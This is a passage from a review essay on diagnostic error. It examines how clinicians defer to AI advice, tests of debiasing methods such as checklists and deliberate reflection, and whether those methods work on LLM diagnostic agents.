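The side that is more accurate overall is also right in more of the disagreements, so a break-even point of 57 means that the agent has to be somewhat more accurate than the reviewer before convincing citations help. CORA met this condition, as it was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements in which one side was right (78%). The same citations would do harm if the reviewer were a specialist as accurate as the agent.

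The physicians had some reason to trust the supported answers more. In those 219 disagreements, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician judged a citation supportive and 67% otherwise. But physicians deferred to CORA in 75% of the supported cases and only 25% of the others, a much bigger difference than the gap in accuracy justifies. A supportive rating had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 for CORA being right, making it far weaker evidence than the swollen calf in the embolism example.

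A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think such passages misled the physicians, since no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. To test whether citations cause the effect, they propose presenting right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages.

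### Explanations

Clinicians can also check an agent's explanation, but early evidence suggested that this gives them little protection. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (AHRQ PSNet, 2024) describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states saw a series of AI predictions with or without explanations. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that systematically biased predictions lowered the 457 clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing acute respiratory failure by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level, and that showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to help. Because this trial measured accuracy against an unaided baseline, it is better evidence of harm than the Pakistani trial with planted errors, which compared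 bad advice with good.

A clinician can check a written explanation against the patient's file more easily than a highlighted patch of an X-ray, which shows where a model found its evidence but not its reasoning. Bihorac describes one of the planted errors from the Pakistani trial, in the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The altered advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead and cited an electromyogram, a test of the muscles' electrical activity. A reader who checked the case would have found no such test.

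Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared written formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation; five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification; or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which included CT or MRI images, and typed the answer as free text.

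| | Diagnosis only | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

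Much of this gain may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. Its first choice was 15 points more accurate in that format than in the ranked list, and radiologists who saw the reasoning did 9.7 points better than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues also compared the formats using only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. But a regression across all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. I think seeing the reasoning probably helps a little, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

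Radiologists who saw a ranked list of alternative diagnoses were more than twice as likely to give GPT-4's wrong diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues had reason to expect such a list to discourage premature closure and anchoring. Radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis more often when GPT-4's explanation was also wrong than when the explanation was correct, so faulty explanations don't seem to have made them more cautious.

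These percentages cover few cases. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the diagnosis alone and four with the reasoning, so the groups faced different mistakes. Most radiologists might have made some of these mistakes unaided, as happened with the lung slides. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. A ranked list may give reviewers the impression that someone has already compared the alternatives and chosen the best one, which would make reading an agent's differential diagnosis a poor substitute for writing their own.

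### Time, experience and confidence

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how time pressure affects reviewers. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images with an estimate from an AI that detects and counts cells and is not a language model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

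Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate brought an expert to the right side. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the experts' average error from about 14 points to about 12.

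The 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, so it understates how often experts accepted a wrong estimate. But some of the 38 changes may be due to chance. An expert who estimated 24% the first time could easily say 26% two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

To estimate how much weight the experts gave the AI, Rosbach and colleagues fitted this model:

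final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

Suppose an expert's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. Ignoring the model's constant term, the final estimate is about 29%, above the 25% threshold. If the sample really contains 20% tumour cells, the laboratory may run a test that is likely to miss a mutation and then trust the negative result.

Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it isn't clear that the experts gave the AI too much weight. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a sensible way to reduce error, and Rosbach and colleagues cite a weight of about one half as rational. The AI's estimates still influenced the experts when they were inaccurate, although less strongly, which is better evidence of a fault. The model may also overstate the AI's influence, because the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both follow the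 true percentage to some extent and would tend to agree even if the expert ignored the AI.

Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight they gave their own from 0.57 to 0.50. It did not make overturned judgements more common: there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. Those made under time pressure were further from the truth (28 points off, compared with 19), but the errors varied so much that this could be chance. A ten-second countdown is also unlike the pressure of a long list of waiting patients. Hurry probably makes reviewers rely on an agent somewhat more, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes them accept more wrong answers.

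For experience and confidence, Rosbach and colleagues used an index of reliance:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

The reliance index is 0 if the expert's estimate doesn't change and 1 if the expert adopts the AI's estimate exactly. The average was 0.51. Across four bands of experience, reliance fell by 0.06 per band, or about 0.18 from experts with under 5 years to those with over 15. Only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years. The index counts movement in any direction, so an expert who goes from 20% to 10% when the AI's estimate is 40% scores 0.25 despite moving away from the AI. Experienced pathologists might therefore score lower partly because their estimates are more consistent. But the result fits the mammogram experiment, in which the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best.

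Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. But those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. The AI may have made them confident by agreeing with them, or they may have followed it because they were already confident in it. A reviewer who feels sure after reading the agent's answer may therefore not have checked it.

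### What happens to doctors who disagree

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November on research into how juries might treat a doctor who overrules an AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan, with serious harm to the patient, and to judge whether the radiologist was liable. Some read that an AI had flagged the abnormality, and others that the AI had missed it too. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the figures for cases the AI also missed.

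| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

For the same mistake, a radiologist is in more legal danger after overruling a correct AI than after agreeing with a wrong one. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein adds that missing something an AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

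This gives doctors a reason to accept an AI's alarms, even false ones. Bernstein worries that they will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves, which costs money and frightens patients. The incentive is weaker when the AI has missed something. If an agent diagnoses heart failure and the reviewer suspects an embolism, the reviewer can order the scan with little legal risk. Fear of lawsuits should therefore lead reviewers to accept more false alarms than missed diagnoses, though a reviewer without a particular suspicion may take some comfort in having agreed with the agent.

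The experiment measured the opinions of people who read a short description, not the verdicts of real juries, and Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. It also didn't measure what radiologists do, so it can't show that fear of being sued leads them to accept wrong diagnoses. Doctors may also face some pressure not to rely on AI. Medical Economics (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 276 clinicians, who tended to see colleagues as less capable if they used AI to make medical decisions.

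The law could change these incentives. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected doctors who follow a faulty AI but not those who overrule a correct one, it would make agreeing with the AI even safer legally.

Doctors don't seem to treat advice differently because it comes from an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which wrong advice did similar damage under either label. Labelling an agent's diagnosis as AI-generated is therefore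 unlikely to make reviewers much more careful. The similar adoption rates don't establish whether reviewers are careful enough already, because doctors could be checking both sources well or checking neither.

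## Which debiasing methods reduce clinicians' diagnostic errors?

Researchers have tested four main ways to prevent premature closure and anchoring in clinicians working without AI: listing alternative diagnoses, checking a first diagnosis against the findings, learning about biases, and learning which findings separate similar diseases. Teaching clinicians about biases has the weakest record. Each of the other methods has reduced errors in at least one experiment, though mainly on hard cases and in studies that used written cases or simulated patients.

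### Listing the alternatives

Differential-diagnosis forcing requires a clinician to name and weigh alternatives before committing to a diagnosis. The simplest version is an instruction to write the alternatives down. A differential diagnosis checklist also lists the possible causes of a complaint, so the clinician doesn't have to recall them all.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, compared listing possible diagnoses with and without a checklist in a randomised experiment with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests and stopping whenever they liked. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group began listing every diagnosis they considered once they knew the patient's complaint, and ranked the list before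 answering. A third group did the same with an alphabetical checklist of 17 diagnoses. The checklist left out the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, and students knew it might be incomplete.

| | Final diagnosis only | Own list | Checklist with the right diagnosis | Checklist without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis right | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis written down at some point | not recorded | 69% | 89% | 66% |
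| Tests ordered, of 30 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Time per case (min:s) | 2:59 | 3:28 | 3:52 | 4:20 |
| Confidence, from 10 to 100 | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |

Only the checklist that included the right diagnosis significantly improved accuracy. The four-point gain from writing one's own list could easily be chance.

Writing a list may have done so little because students did not always choose the right diagnosis after listing it (second row). They listed it in 69% of cases but chose it in only 53%, a gap of about one case in six. A longer list would not have helped them choose. The instruction may not have produced longer lists either. Students wrote down fewer than four diagnoses on average, which Kämmer and colleagues say is about as many as people considered unprompted in earlier studies.

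When the checklist omitted the right diagnosis, students still wrote it down almost as often as those without a checklist (66% against 69%), but they chose it as their final diagnosis less often. They may have doubted it because it wasn't on the checklist. But their accuracy was not significantly lower than that of students who gave only a final diagnosis, so the checklist may have done no harm.

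Kämmer and colleagues argue that this possible harm calls the overall benefit of checklists into question, since no checklist can include everything. Their figures are more encouraging than that. If a checklist includes the right diagnosis for a share *q* of patients, then

expected accuracy = 0.75q + 0.43(1 − q)

This is above 49% whenever *q* is above about 19%. Even at the pessimistic ends of both confidence intervals (a gain of 11 points and a loss of 15), a checklist would help on balance if it included the correct diagnosis for 58% of patients, and a sensible list of 17 causes of breathlessness should do so for far more. But the diseases left off tend to be uncommon, and some may be dangerous. Students were also more confident with an incomplete checklist than with none, which could make them less inclined to keep looking.

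The experiment provides little evidence about premature closure in the sense of stopping a workup too soon. Students in every group ordered most of the available tests, so there was little early stopping to prevent.

Other results for checklists are mixed. Kämmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a differential diagnosis checklist helped only with difficult cases. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of surgical trainees, found no significant difference in errors with and without such checklists. Clinicians can also use a checklist to recheck a diagnosis they have made. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* describes earlier experiments in which this reduced errors in reading ECGs and in diagnosing heart-valve disease, regardless of the clinician's expertise.

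### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection is a structured second look at a diagnosis the clinician has already made. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, set out the steps:

1. Read the case and write down a diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were right but are missing.
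5. Write down an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for any others.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

Their example is a 48-year-old man who suddenly becomes breathless while climbing the stairs, with a cough and a tight chest. He has had two similar attacks in the past month, both during physical work, and each passed within hours. He smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years and has no history of allergy. He is wheezing and the oxygen in his blood is low, but his chest X-ray is clear. A fourth-year medical student's table, shortened here, looked like this:

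| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Wheezing, breathlessness, attacks that follow exertion and pass | Age at onset, no allergy | Visible effort of the neck and chest muscles | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Wheezing, breathlessness, tight chest | Clear X-ray, normal neck veins | Coughing up blood, recent immobility | 2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Wheezing, breathlessness, long-term smoking | Symptoms come and go | Persistent cough, sputum | 3 |

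Wheezing and breathlessness appear in all three rows, so by the student's own account they do little to separate the diagnoses. A doctor who fixed on asthma because of the wheezing might notice this only after filling in the other rows. The column of missing findings is the most relevant to premature closure. In a written case, "recent immobility" is missing because the text doesn't mention it, but with a real patient it may be missing because nobody has asked about it yet.

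In *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008) had 42 residents in Brazil diagnose 16 cases, some by pattern recognition and some by reflection. Reflection improved their diagnoses of complex cases but made no difference to simple ones. In a later experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, reflection raised residents' accuracy by more than 35%, again with no gain on simple cases. Reflection helped medical students on simple cases, but on complex ones they did worse after reflecting than when they went with their first impression.

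Mamede and Schmidt propose that reflection helps people retrieve and reorganise what they already know. A resident who overlooked a finding can recognise its importance when they reconsider the case, but a student who never learned what the finding means has nothing to retrieve and may abandon a correct first impression. This explanation is plausible, although Mamede and Schmidt acknowledge that the mechanism is still unclear.

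*Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010) tested whether reflection counters availability bias. The study induced the bias by first showing residents misleading look-alike cases, as in the later Rotterdam experiment. Second-year residents made errors consistent with the bias. Reflecting on the cases improved their accuracy, and Mamede and Schmidt's review reports that it returned to the level of residents who had not seen the misleading cases. First-year residents also improved, so part of the gain may have had nothing to do with the bias. The review describes similar recoveries from errors caused by distracting findings and by patients' disruptive behaviour.

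Reflection may not help doctors judge how sure to be of a diagnosis. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that students diagnosed skin conditions more accurately after reflecting, but their confidence hardly changed and matched their accuracy no better than before.

### Structure, time or a second look?

A doctor who reflects on a case follows a structure, spends more time and sees the findings again. Any of these could explain the improvement.

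*Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of reconsidering a diagnosis among 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss internal medicine exam. The physicians first diagnosed eight difficult written cases as quickly as they could without jeopardising accuracy. They then saw each case again and gave a final diagnosis. One group had no further instructions, while the other groups had to write down findings that supported their first diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both. The researchers scored each diagnosis 1, 0.5 or 0 for accuracy.

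| Instruction for the second look | First score | Final score | Time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 s |
| List findings for | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 s |
| List findings against | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 s |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 s |
| All physicians | 0.22 | 0.26 | 108 s |

Scores rose significantly overall, and the gains did not differ significantly between groups. Mamede and colleagues conclude that returning to the case was enough. However, the group without instructions gained only 0.02, while the others gained 0.04 to 0.07, and the researchers had designed the experiment to detect only medium or larger differences, so writing down evidence may still have a modest benefit. Looking for contrary evidence also showed no sign of working better than looking for supporting evidence, which is surprising if the main problem is that doctors ignore findings that don't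 fit.

Extra time by itself seems to do little. Mamede and colleagues cite an experiment by Norman and colleagues in which physicians were no more accurate when told to be careful and reflective than when told to be quick. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees given 30 minutes for their cases did no better than those given 15, but the group with more time spent only 16 seconds more per case. There is better evidence for looking at the findings again. In an experiment on heart examinations by Sibbald and colleagues, also cited in *Think Twice*, reviewing a diagnosis helped only when physicians could go back to the case.

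It is less clear whether the structure matters. In an earlier review, Mamede and Schmidt found that the benefits were particularly large when instructions confronted physicians with evidence from the case. But their later review also cites a study in which simply processing a case a second time worked as well as the full procedure. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and concluded that guided reflection brought consistent improvements. However, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested a short and a long version on 186 students in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* and found that neither improved accuracy.

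An experiment by Ilgen and colleagues with almost 400 clinicians casts the most doubt on forcing clinicians to make a differential diagnosis. Those in the reflection group listed the three most likely diagnoses for each case, then wrote down which features each diagnosis did and did not explain. This did not make them more accurate.

Mamede and Schmidt reply that the clinicians did the steps in the wrong order. In deliberate reflection, an alternative comes to mind because the clinician has just found evidence that doesn't fit the first diagnosis. Listing three diagnoses at the start makes an unexpected one less likely to emerge. The Berlin students who wrote their own lists also gained little, which fits this account. But Mamede and Schmidt offered the explanation after seeing the result, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to compare different instructions. A direct test would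 have all clinicians fill in the same table, with half naming the alternatives first and half naming them one at a time.

### Teaching doctors about bias

Courses teach doctors about common biases and "cognitive forcing strategies", which are rules for interrupting those biases, such as always looking for a second diagnosis after finding the first. The aim is for doctors to spot and correct anchoring in their own thinking without filling in a table for every patient.

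In a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014), such training did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases, as *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports. The same review describes a more favourable trial by Jenkins, in which mental health professionals who learned about cognitive errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children made fewer errors than untrained colleagues on vignettes designed to provoke those errors. This training covered a single diagnosis, so it may have worked partly by teaching the professionals more about bipolar disorder, and the vignettes closely matched what they had learned.

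O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist that doctors could use with any patient. Its name, SLOW, stands for four prompts: am I *sure*; what should I *look* for, what is *lacking* and how do the findings *link* together; what if the *opposite* is true; and what is the *worst* case? They aimed the third prompt at anchoring. Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, and half of the participants, chosen at random, had to complete the checklist after each case.

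The SLOW group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1. O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted 168 participants, but only 76 of about 300 volunteers gave usable answers. Even with this small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.94 to 0.45 cases) excludes the improvement they had hoped for, which was 10 percentage points, or one more case in ten. The heavy dropout is a bigger concern than the sample size, because people who persist with an anonymous online quiz may not be typical doctors.

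The tool also did not slow people down by a statistically significant amount. The SLOW group spent about 11 seconds longer per case, and some participants may have clicked through the prompts without much thought. Prompts also can't supply missing skills. Nearly everyone got the case on base rates wrong, and asking people whether they are sure won't teach them how to combine a test result with a disease's frequency.

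In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students talked through the cases aloud, most of them using the tool. They liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. O'Sullivan and Schofield thought considering the opposite led many participants to safer plans, even when the diagnosis was still wrong. That would be a benefit that counting correct diagnoses doesn't capture, but the interviews were not a controlled test.

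Bias training has often received good reviews without changing results. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* concludes that courses on reasoning and bias have had little or no effect whenever researchers measured trainees' diagnoses. In 2026, Norman repeated that there is little evidence that learning to recognise specific biases reduces errors. Other authors still recommend the training. For example, *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* favours continuing education on biases and a seven-step mnemonic, DECLARE, that begins with the differential diagnosis. It lists better recognition of biases as a benefit of simulation training, but doctors can still commit biases they have learned to recognise.

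### Learning what separates look-alike diseases

Researchers who blame errors mainly on gaps in knowledge would rather teach doctors about the diseases they confuse. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, with 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

Each resident spent up to two hours on written cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, they filled in a table like the one used in deliberate reflection. They then underlined findings that several diagnoses shared, circled those that belonged to only one, and listed the findings that would help them decide. Finally, they compared their table with one completed by four experts and marked what they had overlooked.

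A week later, the residents completed two tasks that they believed were unrelated studies. They first judged a suggested diagnosis of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed six new cases. Three cases involved jaundice and resembled hepatitis, and three involved diarrhoea and resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but all six had other causes. A resident who had just seen hepatitis would therefore be at risk of availability bias on the jaundice cases but not on the diarrhoea cases.

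The published comparison is easy to misread because every resident trained on one of the two groups of diseases. Residents in the "non-immunised" group had trained on the diseases that the misleading case did *not* resemble. Sorting the scores by whether residents had trained on the diseases in question makes the pattern clearer:

| Test cases | Trained on these diseases | Trained on the other group |
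|---|---|---|
| Resembled the misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Did not resemble it | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Training raised residents' accuracy by 0.16 on the cases where they were at risk of bias (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). On cases without that risk, the difference was only 0.05 and could be due to chance. Across the three cases with a risk of bias, residents who had trained on the other group of diseases gave the misleading diagnosis 0.60 times on average, twice as often as residents who had trained on the relevant diseases.

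This is the best evidence that a method can protect clinicians in advance, because the residents had no special instructions during the test. But the new cases involved diseases from the training, so residents may have thought of coeliac disease, for example, more readily because they had practised it the week before. If that were the whole explanation, though, training should also have helped more on the other cases than it did. Mamede and colleagues expect the protection to fade without repetition, and they didn't test whether it extends to anchoring.

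Knowing which findings distinguish two diseases should also help against anchoring, because a doctor who has learned that a finding is common in embolism and rare in heart failure is more likely to notice that it favors embolism. However, the exercise can't make a doctor order a test, and it covers only the diseases a teacher has included.

Deliberate reflection also seems to be a good way to acquire this knowledge. In one experiment in Mamede and Schmidt's review, fourth-year students practised on cases of chest pain and jaundice by giving an immediate diagnosis, adding a differential diagnosis, or reflecting. Those who reflected did worst on a test straight afterwards but best a week later. In a follow-up, students who had reflected on heart attack cases were also better at recognising stable angina, which they had not practised. Giving students the diagnoses to compare, or an expert's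 completed table, worked better than leaving them to think of alternatives themselves. Mamede and Schmidt therefore recommend the method more confidently for teaching than for everyday practice, where several questions remain open.

### What the gains cost

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 students and medical professionals, on tools meant for use while diagnosing patients. It excluded educational programmes. The results varied a good deal, but less so after the researchers removed three experiments in which participants had trained with the tool first. The remaining experiments gave an average effect (Hedges' g) of 0.20, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.29. At that effect size, the average clinician using a tool would outscore about 58% of clinicians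 without one.

Staal and colleagues call the benefit small but clinically important. They found no significant differences between subgroups, so their analysis doesn't show which tools work best or who benefits most. It may have included too few studies of each kind to detect such differences, so it also doesn't contradict the individual experiments in which reflection helped only on hard cases.

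A small gain may still be worthwhile if the method takes little time. The table shows the estimated time each method took per additional correct diagnosis. Half marks count as half a correct diagnosis, and the last two rows depend on assumptions.

| Method | Gain | Time | Time per additional right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist, right diagnosis listed for half the patients | 10 points | 67 s per case | 11 min |
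| Short second look | 4–5 points | 108 s per case | About 40 min |
| Full deliberate reflection, if it raises accuracy from 30% to 42% | 12 points | 6 min per case | 50 min |
| Look-alike exercise, if 20 misleading cases follow while it still works | 16 points | 2 hours once | About 40 min |

The assumed gain for deliberate reflection is based on *Think Twice*, which reports that earlier studies found relative improvements of 40% or more on complex cases with five to seven minutes of reflection. By this estimate, deliberate reflection corrects more diagnoses than a short second look and takes a similar amount of time per corrected diagnosis. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the participants ranged from students to qualified physicians and the cases differed in difficulty. Checklists appear to take the least time per corrected diagnosis partly because students have the most to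 gain from a reminder.

For a patient with a dangerous disease, spending 40 minutes per corrected diagnosis would be well worth it. But a doctor who spent six minutes reflecting on each of 20 patients would need two extra hours, and would gain nothing on the straightforward cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) reports that when the 2010 experiment appeared, Steven Pauker and John Wong objected in an editorial that it ignored this extra time. They argued that doctors must use reflection selectively, and that nobody had explained how to tell when a mental shortcut was about to mislead.

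A doctor who has closed a case too early may feel no need to reflect. In the Berlin experiment, students' confidence averaged 72 out of 100 when they were right and 57 when they were wrong, but the scores overlapped heavily. Reflecting only on low-confidence cases would catch some errors but miss the confident ones. Doctors could instead reflect whenever a missed diagnosis would be especially dangerous, however sure they feel, though none of these experiments tested that rule.

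A second look can also replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Average scores in *Think Twice* rose by 4 to 5 points, but a 5-point gain could come from 5 corrections and no new errors per 100 cases, or from 15 corrections and 10 new errors. The second would be much worse, especially if the newly missed diagnoses were more urgent than the corrected ones. The clearest sign of harm is the experiment in which reflection made students worse at diagnosing complex cases. Future trials should report both corrections and new errors, as the experiments on AI advice often do.

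### Evidence from real practice

Nobody has shown that these methods reduce errors in ordinary clinical work. According to Mamede and Schmidt, researchers have tested deliberate reflection only with vignettes that contain all the information needed for the diagnosis. Such experiments can show whether reflection helps doctors weigh findings better, which is relevant to anchoring, but not whether it leads them to order a scan for a patient they would otherwise have sent home.

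The Berlin experiment came closer because students chose their own tests, but neither the prompt nor the checklist changed the number or relevance of the tests they ordered. *Diagnostic Reboot* also notes a lack of real-world data on slower, more analytical reasoning, especially for hospital patients.

Staal and colleagues suggest that hospitals could adopt reasoning tools routinely, but they also call for larger studies and evaluations in practice. Routine use is reasonable for a brief checklist, which takes about a minute and seems to carry a low risk of harm. The case for requiring full deliberate reflection on every patient is much weaker. A hospital could test either method by introducing it in some emergency departments before others and following patients for a month, as Ly and colleagues did when they looked for missed embolisms in veterans' records. It would also have to count the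 extra scans, because doctors who consider more diagnoses could end up testing for too many.

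## Do the same methods work on agents?

Each of the four clinical methods has a counterpart in an agent. A developer can put a warning about bias in the prompt, require the agent to list alternatives, add a separate step that checks each diagnosis before submission, or let the agent look up the findings that separate similar diseases. Time is less of an obstacle than for clinicians, because another model call costs little. Software can also block submission until the check is complete.

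The right remedy depends on the fault. Hu and colleagues suggest better calibration for a model that is too confident in a wrong diagnosis, training on when to ask or abstain for one that answers even when its confidence is low, and wider coverage of plausible diagnoses for one that favours common diseases. These are sensible starting points, but an agent may have all three faults at once.

### Warnings in the prompt

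A test from August 2026 gives little reason to rely on prompts that warn models about bias. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (Choudhury and Saha, 2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models on 300 exam cases, each written in three patients' voices with the same correct answer. A bias-aware prompt told the models to focus on clinical evidence and to ignore writing style and background unless clinically relevant. The table compares this prompt with a plain one. "Mixed" cases are those a model got right in one voice and wrong in another.

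| Model | Accuracy, plain → bias-aware | Mixed cases, plain → bias-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.4% → 39.9% | 36.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% → 48.6% | 42.3% → 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% → 56.2% | 32.0% → 31.7% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and the smallest model became less consistent. The models are old and weak, and the experiment tested how sensitive they were to a patient's wording, not to an early hypothesis. No physician checked that the three versions of each case were clinically equivalent, so some of the changed answers may have been justified.

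Results with larger models are not much better. Telling models to ignore the patient's manner closed only 14% of the gap in Singh and colleagues' experiment, and Srirag and colleagues found that asking for a plan first, or taking a majority vote of five answers, did not fix the triage models. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested two remedies for stigmatising language in clinical notes, using whichever model had shown the most bias in each scenario. The model either reasoned step by step or rewrote the note in neutral language before deciding. Neither remedy helped substantially, and rewriting did worse than reasoning. But in Singh and colleagues' experiment, rewriting a patient's story as a clinical summary halved the gap. Models may be better at condensing a story than at recognising a loaded word in a note that already sounds clinical.

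Prompts sometimes help. Handler and colleagues' safety prompt reduced inappropriate answers in every model, and *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites a survey of six cognitive biases in which making models aware of a bias worked well. I suspect "abstain unless you are highly confident" works better than "ignore irrelevant details" because a model can follow it without identifying its own bias. Testing this would require giving the same models both kinds of instruction on the same cases.

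### Listing and weighing

It is easy to make an agent produce a differential diagnosis, but harder to make it weigh the diagnoses against each other. The prompt for *MedClarify* (2026), an agent that asks follow-up questions, requires five specific diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It assigns 0.6 to 0.9 to any "possible" diagnosis, so all five could score 0.7, although the probabilities of competing explanations can't add up to more than 1.

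Giving an agent a list of possible diagnoses doesn't by itself prevent premature closure. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, every agent had ten candidate diagnoses, including the right one, before it saw any evidence, yet Qwen3-8B nearly always submitted its diagnosis early.

Agents may also produce poor differential diagnoses. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites PrIME-LLM, an evaluation of 21 models that were worse at generating a differential than at giving the final diagnosis. Part of this gap may arise because a differential comes earlier, when less information is available. *H-DDx* (2025) points out that most evaluations check only whether the right diagnosis is somewhere on the list, so a list full of misleading suggestions can still get a perfect score.

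*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026), a study of interactive problem diagnosis that isn't specifically medical, measures how well a system lists possible answers separately from how well it chooses among them. Its system scored 79.2 for the answers it chose, but would have scored 89.2 if it had always chosen the best candidate on its list. Removing the step that adds new hypotheses lowered the best-candidate score by 9.9 points but the score for chosen answers by only 2.7, so most of the benefit of a longer list was lost when the system chose an answer. The Berlin medical students had the same trouble choosing from their own lists.

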